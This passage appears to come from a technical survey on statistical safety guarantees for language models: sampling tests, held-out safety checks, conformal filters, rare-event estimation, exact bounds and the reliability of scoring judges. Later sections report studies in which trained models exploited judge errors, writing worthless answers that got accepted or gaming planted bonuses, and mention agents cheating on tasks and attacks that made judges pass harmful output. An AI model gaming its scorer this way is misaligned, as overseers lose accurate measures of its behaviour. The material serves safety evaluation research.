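Most users' prompts will not be on any list. If the developer draws 299 prompts at random from the same source as future users' prompts, samples one output for each, and finds no violations, the average satisfaction rate over that source is at least 0.99, with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for a single prompt, but the result bounds only the average rate, not the rate for each prompt.

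The developer can also test a chance constraint, such as R(x) ≥ 0.99 on at least 99% of prompts. If the model did not meet this constraint, more than 1% of prompts would each have a violation rate above 1%, so a random output to a random prompt would fail the oracle's check with probability above 0.0001. If the developer samples one output from each of 29,956 prompts and all of them pass, the model meets the constraint with 95% confidence. A developer with fewer prompts can instead sample 299 outputs from each of 314 prompts, or 93,886 in total.

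The 95% means that a model that misses the requirement passes the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the share of prompts on which the model is safe, or the probability that this particular model is safe. The requirement concerns only the source of the prompts, not every possible prompt. If one request in 10,000 is of some dangerous kind, a sample of 299 prompts contains none of that kind 97% of the time.

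### A test that can reject the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, a training method that includes a held-out test. HC-RLHF extends Safe RLHF and limits the same average harm cost.

1. The program splits the data into a part for training and a part for the safety test.
2. It trains a candidate model to be helpful while keeping the average cost, plus a safety margin, below the limit.
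3. It computes the candidate's costs on the test part and derives an upper limit for the true average.
4. If this upper limit is acceptable, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

The margin in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass in step 4. It also corrects for the overconfidence that arises because training compares many versions of the model on the same data. The upper limit in step 3, which comes from Student's t-test, is the sample mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size.

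Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of their method returning an unsafe model is no higher than a chosen limit, which they set to 10% in their experiment. A result of "No Solution Found" counts as safe.

In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, on datasets of 1,000 examples, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this would be just enough to show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, since 0.9³⁰ is about 4%. But the datasets were resamples of the same data. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

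In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, used 4,000 more for the safety test, and tried five cost limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each setting only once. Although HC-RLHF is stricter, it didn't seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model's answers more helpful than the Safe RLHF model's on 55 of 100 test prompts and less helpful on 30.

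The guarantee assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. This is a reasonable approximation for large samples of ordinary costs but a bad one for rare violations. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the test finds no violations, the standard deviation is zero. The t-test's upper limit on the violation rate is then also zero, which no finite sample can justify. For 4,000 outputs without a violation, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.06% at 90% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need the normal distribution but would give a limit of 1.7% for the same sample.

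A developer can't keep testing new candidates until one passes, because the chance of passing an unsafe one grows with each test. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 65%, even with fresh test data each time. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

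### Tuning a filter on calibration prompts

Conformal risk control tunes a system so that its expected loss on the next prompt stays below a limit. Suppose a developer adds a filter with adjustable strictness to a language model. For each of 99 calibration prompts, the developer samples an output and finds how strict the filter must be to stop a violation, then sets the filter to the strictest of these 99 settings. If the next user's prompt comes from the same source, each of the 100 prompts is equally likely to need the strictest setting. The system therefore releases a violation on the new prompt with probability at most 1%.

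This argument needs exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration prompts and the new prompt could have arrived in any order with equal probability. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, the model or the filter. *Conformal risk control* extends the idea to any loss with a known maximum that doesn't rise as the filter becomes stricter. It picks the least strict setting for which

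(sum of the calibration losses + maximum loss) / (n + 1)

is within the limit. With 999 prompts, 0-or-1 losses and a limit of 1%, the setting may allow nine violations among the calibration prompts.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies the method to language models treated as black boxes, and mentions safety violations and factual errors as losses the method could limit. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves a similar bound for a system that generates several outputs for a prompt and picks its response from them at random, with probabilities that depend on a tuned parameter.

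This method needs 99 prompts, compared with 299 in the earlier test, because its guarantee is weaker. The 1% limit applies to the violation rate averaged over possible calibration samples as well as over new prompts. If the developer happens to draw 99 easy prompts, the filter will be too lenient and will stay that way. With a finely adjustable filter, the true violation rate can be above 1% for up to 37% of calibration samples. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, not for each one. *Sample then Identify* (2024), which controls risk in models that handle images as well as text, acknowledges that its guarantees are not conditional on individual data points.

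Exchangeability breaks when an attacker studies the system before choosing a prompt, or when the questions users ask change. *C-RAG* (2024) measures the effect on models that look up documents before answering, using test data reweighted to simulate a shift. It measures the size of the shift by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The risk bound rose linearly with this distance and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2, and the observed risks stayed within the bound.

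A distance of 0.2 is a modest change, corresponding to about 8% of requests being of a kind that never appeared in calibration. If the system violated the oracle on all of those and on 1% of the rest, its average violation rate would rise from 1% to nearly 9%.

A developer who knows how the prompts have changed can correct for it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives more weight to calibration prompts that have become more common, and can estimate these weights from new prompts without scoring any outputs. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) covers sudden changes and gradual drift. But reweighting cannot account for prompts that the calibration sample could never have included.

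### Forecasting the worst prompt

These tests become impractical when violations are very rare. Jones and colleagues instead measure each test query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst query is multiplied by about the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, about two thirds of its previous value. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 6.1, and one more to 4.1.

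| Queries | −ln p | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The targets included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, two Anthropic models from 2024.

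The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the share rose to 86%. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

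In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so outputs that gave the same information in other words didn't count. A program can compute this probability without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 outputs per query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the text. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the worst queries had much higher probabilities, which are easier to estimate. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

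The result is a forecast with no confidence level. It depends on ten queries, so a different test set can change it considerably. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt.

### Estimating a small violation rate

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the violation rate of a single prompt from fewer samples. To show why a few samples can mislead, they first gave five open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training. The table compares the reply formed by choosing the most likely token at each step with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

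| Model | Harmful most likely reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One method estimates the violation rate by importance sampling. It steers the model's internal activations so that the model refuses less often, then samples from this unsafe version. Each violating output is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are violations, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated violation rate is 50 · 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 outputs to produce one violation on average.

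The ideal unsafe version would be the original model conditioned on violating the oracle, just as q\* at δ = 1 is the original model conditioned on satisfying it. Nobody can sample from this ideal version efficiently, so the researchers search for the steering strength that comes closest to it. They can also blend in the original model's probabilities or switch back to that model after the first few tokens, which keeps the weights from varying too much.

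The importance sampling estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison can't confirm estimates of much smaller violation rates, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no violations. Importance sampling is correct on average, but any single estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of violation that the original model produces.

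Small changes in a request's wording had a large effect on the estimated violation rate. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make violations more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated violation rate was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase it was 19%. For another request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate was exactly 0, but for one paraphrase it was 14%. A satisfaction rate measured on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of the rate on even a close paraphrase.

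The researchers also used the estimates for 30% of their paraphrases to accurately predict the chance of finding a high-risk prompt among the other 70%. They split the paraphrases at random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests. The experiment therefore doesn't test new kinds of requests.

The method requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also uses the model's internals, adaptively sampling its activations to look for rare events. According to the paper, such sampling is hard to apply directly to text because text is discrete.

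### Computing bounds for one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaces sampling with a systematic search through a model's possible replies to one prompt. The program computes lower and upper bounds on R(x), and the true value always lies between them.

The program keeps a list of unresolved beginnings of replies and their probabilities. At first the list contains only the empty reply, with probability 1. The program then repeats two steps.

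1. It takes the most probable item from the list.
2. If the item is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens, and adds every continuation to the list. If the item is a finished reply, the program asks the oracle whether it passes.

The lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies that passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Everything on the list could still pass or fail, so its total probability is the gap between the bounds.

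Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the reply ends right after either token with probability 0.8. The oracle accepts the reply "A" and rejects the reply "B".

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the empty reply | 0 | 1 |
| Extend A | 0 | 1 |
| Check the finished reply "A" (probability 0.56): it passes | 0.56 | 1 |
| Extend B | 0.56 | 1 |
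| Check the finished reply "B" (probability 0.24): it fails | 0.56 | 0.76 |

After running the model three times, the program has proved that the model's expected score on this prompt is below the threshold of 0.9, although it has not checked any longer replies.

The search stops when no item on the list has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always taking the most probable item reaches this point with the fewest runs of the model. A continuation can't be more probable than its beginning, so any method has to extend every beginning whose probability is above the tolerance, and this method extends only those.

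### Which oracles and models BEAVER can handle

The first version, from December 2025, required the black-box oracle to check a constraint whose violations are permanent, so that once the beginning of a reply breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it. A ban on a word meets this condition, but a requirement to include a word doesn't, because a reply that lacks the word so far may still add it. The first version checked the oracle after every token and discarded beginnings that failed. With an arbitrary oracle, it could have discarded beginnings of acceptable replies, which would have made the upper bound too low.

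A later revision removes this restriction by calling the oracle only on finished replies. It therefore works with any black-box oracle that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The verdict can also depend on the prompt, since the prompt stays fixed throughout the search. The program still needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model that returns only text. The bounds apply only to sampling at temperature 1 and to replies up to a maximum length.

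### How tight the bounds are, and what they cost

In the first version's experiments, models answered mathematical word problems with short algebraic expressions, and the program could run the model at most 100 times per problem. For Qwen3-4B, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a correct answer were 0.343 and 0.356. Across four models, the widest average gap between the bounds was 0.044. The answers averaged only 12 tokens, and the program could discard invalid expressions early.

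The revised version tests five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for insecure code, toxic text and leaks of private email addresses. Each task has 300 prompts, which combine a request with an instruction meant to provoke violations. Replies have at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two. The table shows the results for toxicity, with a threshold of 0.9.

| Model | Average bounds on R(x) | Proved below 0.9 | Proved at least 0.9 | Undecided |
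|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The oracle here is stricter than an ordinary toxicity classifier because it rejects a reply if any beginning of it scores 0.5 or more, even if the finished text doesn't. On insecure code, 46% of the prompts remained undecided across the five models. Each prompt took about two minutes on average, but the researchers ran 32 at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes, using one high-end graphics processor for most models and two for the largest.

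Proving that a model meets a threshold is usually harder than proving that it fails. The program can refute δ = 0.9 by finding violating replies with a total probability above 0.1, but to confirm it, the program must find passing replies with a total probability of 0.9, or 0.99 for δ = 0.99. In the experiments, the program also set aside the least likely tokens at every step to save memory, up to 1% of the probability or more, and counted them as unresolved. Over 32 tokens, this alone can leave more than a quarter of the total probability unresolved, so proving δ = 0.99 would often need different settings.

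The main obstacle to computing bounds is the length of the reply. Suppose every token of a 32-token reply is a choice between two equally likely options. With the tolerance of 0.001 from the toxicity experiment, the search stops after 1,023 runs of the model. By then it has reached only the tenth token and has not completed any replies, so the bounds are still 0 and 1. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows explosively with the length of the reply. When a model writes out its reasoning first, they sample the reasoning and compute bounds only for the answer.

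The paper reports that BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts to be below the threshold as a sampling method did. That method adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it has drawn, so its bounds also hold with certainty, but it makes poor use of its samples. An ordinary statistical test would do much better. If four of ten random replies are violations, R(x) is below 0.9 with more than 95% confidence. Ten replies of 32 tokens take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged between 447 and 595 on the four larger models. A developer who can accept a 5% risk of error often doesn't need the certainty that BEAVER provides.

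Each bound covers only one prompt. To generalize to other prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample and compute a confidence interval for the share on which a model falls below the threshold. With 95% confidence, each of the five models leaks a listed email address with probability above 10% on at least 42% of the email prompts. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the results support it only for email. The same calculation can also show how often a model meets the threshold. Qwen3-4B provably meets it on 142 toxicity prompts, so with 95% confidence it does so on at least 41% of prompts from that source.

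## How far the scoring oracle can be trusted

Every proof, test and bound described so far concerns the score C(x, y). When the oracle is a keyword check, the score is the property the developer wants. But a toxicity classifier only estimates how people would judge a text, so a model can meet the threshold and still write toxic text that the classifier misses.

### From flagged outputs to true violations

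Let f be the share of a model's outputs that the oracle flags by scoring them 0, and v the share that really are violations. The oracle misses a share m of the violations and wrongly flags a share a of the acceptable outputs. The flagged outputs are the violations it catches plus its false alarms:

f = v · (1 − m) + (1 − v) · a, and so v = (f − a) / (1 − m − a).

Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges, which are language models that score other models' outputs.

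A model that meets δ = 0.99 exactly has an f of 1%, whatever share of violations the oracle misses. If the oracle raises no false alarms but misses 20% of violations, the true violation rate is 0.01 / 0.8, or 1.25%. If training has instead left mostly violations that the oracle misses 90% of the time, the true rate is 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%.

The miss rate depends on what the model writes as well as on the oracle. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs raised the miss rates of common safety judges by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. It also found that deliberate attacks made some judges label every harmful output safe.

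At δ = 1, any remaining violations are ones that the oracle misses. Their presence alone doesn't mean that the model has learned to exploit the oracle. If 5% of the original model's outputs are violations and the oracle catches 80% of them, q\* drops the 4% of outputs that the oracle catches and rescales the other 96%. The missed violations grow only from 1% to 1.04% of outputs, and the true violation rate falls from 5% to about 1%.

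False alarms also distort training. If an oracle wrongly flags 2% of a harmless model's outputs, the model cannot meet a threshold of δ = 0.99 until it stops writing some of those acceptable texts. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, reports that PerspectiveAPI disproportionately flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and texts about LGBTQIA+ people. Training a model to satisfy PerspectiveAPI would therefore push it to avoid all three.

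### Optimizing against an imperfect scorer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a learned score can drift from the quality it is meant to represent. They studied reward models, which predict which of two replies people would prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores. As optimization continued, the true score first rose and then fell.

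For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score followed the formula

d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model

and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) and is back to zero at twice that value. According to the formula, a developer who goes to four times the best KL divergence loses everything gained. In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and gave no measurably better true score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

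More comparison data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of this experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, that the true gain grows at most with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This law fitted their measurements closely. It implies that a hundred times as many comparisons allows only about 4.6 nats more divergence before the gain levels off.

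Both studies measure average quality, using one model in place of human judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced specific scoring errors. One judge scored each reply normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of the two and tracked the normal score separately. In six of eight settings, the sum kept rising while the normal score fell or levelled off.

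On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following dataset, the model began exploiting the bonus for favoured words at step 116, but the one for self-praise only at step 478, so a short trial run could have missed it. Because the researchers planted the bonus, these results show what a bias can do but not how often real judges have one this strong.

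Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit errors that seven model judges already made when grading mathematics. A rule-based checker, hidden from the model during training, supplied the correct verdicts. In 12 of 36 main runs, the model learned to write worthless answers that the judge accepted. A judge's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one.

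A better predictor was what Lyu and colleagues call exposure. This is the rate at which the starting model writes a given kind of worthless answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that the judge accepts. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the kind with the highest exposure. It did so only on problems that the starting model rarely solved.

The formula for q\* also suggests that oracle errors matter most on prompts where the original model rarely passes. At δ = 1, wrongly accepted outputs of a given kind make up a share of q\* equal to their exposure divided by R(x). If the original model writes one such output in every 1,000 and the oracle always accepts it, such outputs make up 0.11% of q\* when R(x) is 0.9, but half of q\* when R(x) is 0.002.

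Lyu and colleagues had to make exploitation more likely before they could study it, so they fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model to write exploiting answers at known rates and used no KL penalty. Without that preparation, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The 2024 detoxification runs may therefore have avoided exploitation, but we can't tell from the published results, because Meng and colleagues graded each model with the same scorer that had supplied its training labels.

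### When the oracle changes

An oracle can also change after a developer has tested a model against it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with PerspectiveAPI in February 2023. The published dataset, scored before September 2020, had 21,744 toxic prompts, defined as those scoring above 0.5. After rescoring, there were 11,676. This is a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%.

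The dataset's creators chose its full sentences so that a quarter fell into each of four equal score ranges. The table shows how the same sentences scored later.

| Score of at least | Published scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 5% |

With a cutoff of 0.5, a model that produced exactly these sentences would have a satisfaction rate of 0.5 under the old version and 0.75 under the new one.

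Such changes also affect comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, scored each model's toxicity when the model was added and kept those results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of its 37 models, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them and the ranking changed for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compares fresh scores for a new method with old published scores for its competitors may credit the method with an improvement that came from the API.

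Users could not avoid this by staying with one version. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, retrained the model without offering fixed versions or a log of changes. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw accepted access requests only until February 2026. From 2027, nobody will be able to test whether a model meets a threshold defined by PerspectiveAPI.

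Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to compare a replacement with the original on the same texts. But testing the expected-score condition requires scores for new outputs, which no archive contains.

### Cutoffs and other settings to fix

Because Meng and colleagues reported mean PerspectiveAPI scores, their results don't show what share of outputs exceeded the training cutoff of 0.1, or any other cutoff. The table gives the smallest and largest shares compatible with two of those means.

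| Cutoff | Original model, mean 0.315 | Trained model, mean 0.261 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% to 100% | 18% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% to 63% | 0% to 52% |
| 0.7 | 0% to 45% | 0% to 37% |

The ranges overlap too much for the means to prove that violations became rarer at any of these cutoffs. They probably did, since the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen roughly halved under the other classifier. Satisfaction rates are also hard to compare across studies because the cutoffs vary. Pozzobon and colleagues used 0.5, and Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as an example of an ad hoc choice.

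The score is little help in choosing a cutoff. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it doesn't correspond to severity or to the share of readers who would object, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that one reader in ten would find the text toxic.

Others can check a guarantee only if the developer fixes and publishes the oracle's version, the cutoff, the sampling settings and the maximum output length. For a model judge, the version includes its instructions as well as its weights. Length matters because longer outputs have more room for violations. If each stretch of 32 tokens independently has a 1% chance of containing a violation, the satisfaction rate is 0.99 for 32 tokens and 0.904 for 320.

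The oracle may score only the beginning of a long output. PerspectiveAPI scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation omits. The 32-token outputs of the 2024 experiments would normally fit within that limit, but anything after roughly the first 80 words of a longer answer could not affect the score.

Fixing the oracle's version makes a result repeatable but also preserves the oracle's errors. As people invent new slurs and coded expressions, an old classifier misses more of them, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that this justified retraining PerspectiveAPI. A developer who switches to an updated oracle has to test the model again, because a result obtained with the old version may not hold under the new one.

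### Checking the oracle with people, other oracles and corrections

An audit can find missed violations only if it includes outputs that passed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers read 6,642 replies to harmful requests, and one judge had flagged every reply as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labellers rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, although its printed percentages are swapped. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The audit reveals many false alarms, but it can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

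If people find no violation in 299 randomly chosen outputs that passed, the earlier sampling calculation gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of all passed outputs are violations. But the calculation treats the human labels as correct. In the same study, a review of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. The 5% disagreement is larger than the 1% of violations that δ = 0.99 allows.

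A second oracle can catch some of the violations the first one misses. If two oracles each miss 20% of violations independently, and an output must pass both, 4% of violations get through. If they miss the same violations, 20% still get through. Requiring an output to pass both can also double the number of false alarms.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that their errors are independent. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges decided whether AI agents had cheated on machine learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of cases chosen to be difficult. Both judges agreed on 23 of these cases, matching the human label in 18 and making the same mistake in the other five. These cases don't show how often the judges share mistakes on ordinary runs.

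A developer can also keep one oracle out of training and use it only for testing. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for exploiting errors unique to that oracle. Meng and colleagues had two toxicity scorers and could have graded each model with the scorer not used to train it. This check would still miss errors that both scorers share.

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a measured violation rate for the judge's known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those error rates, which people estimate by labelling a calibration set. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a judge's estimated error rates to test whether the true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. When violations are rare, small calibration errors matter. If the judge flags 1% of outputs and misses 20% of violations, the estimated violation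 rate is 1.25% with no false alarms, but 0.63% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

The correction can fail badly when a developer reuses error rates from another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − m − a). In its tests, judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. For one judge on biology questions, 1 − m − a was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison with shared error rates, the corrected estimate ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

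Training can cause the same problem, because the model may make different kinds of violations afterwards. In the example with 1% of outputs flagged, a developer who measured a miss rate of 20% before training would estimate a violation rate of 1.25% after training, even if the miss rate had risen to 90% and the true violation rate was 10%.

Measuring the miss rate again after training takes many labels. At a true violation rate of 1.25%, finding 50 violations means labeling about 4,000 random outputs. Collecting violations from elsewhere takes less labeling, but the oracle may miss those more or less often than the ones the model produces. Agreement with human labels on a small calibration set may also not hold on a larger set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 software directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time there, but only 51.9% on the full set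 of 54 repositories.
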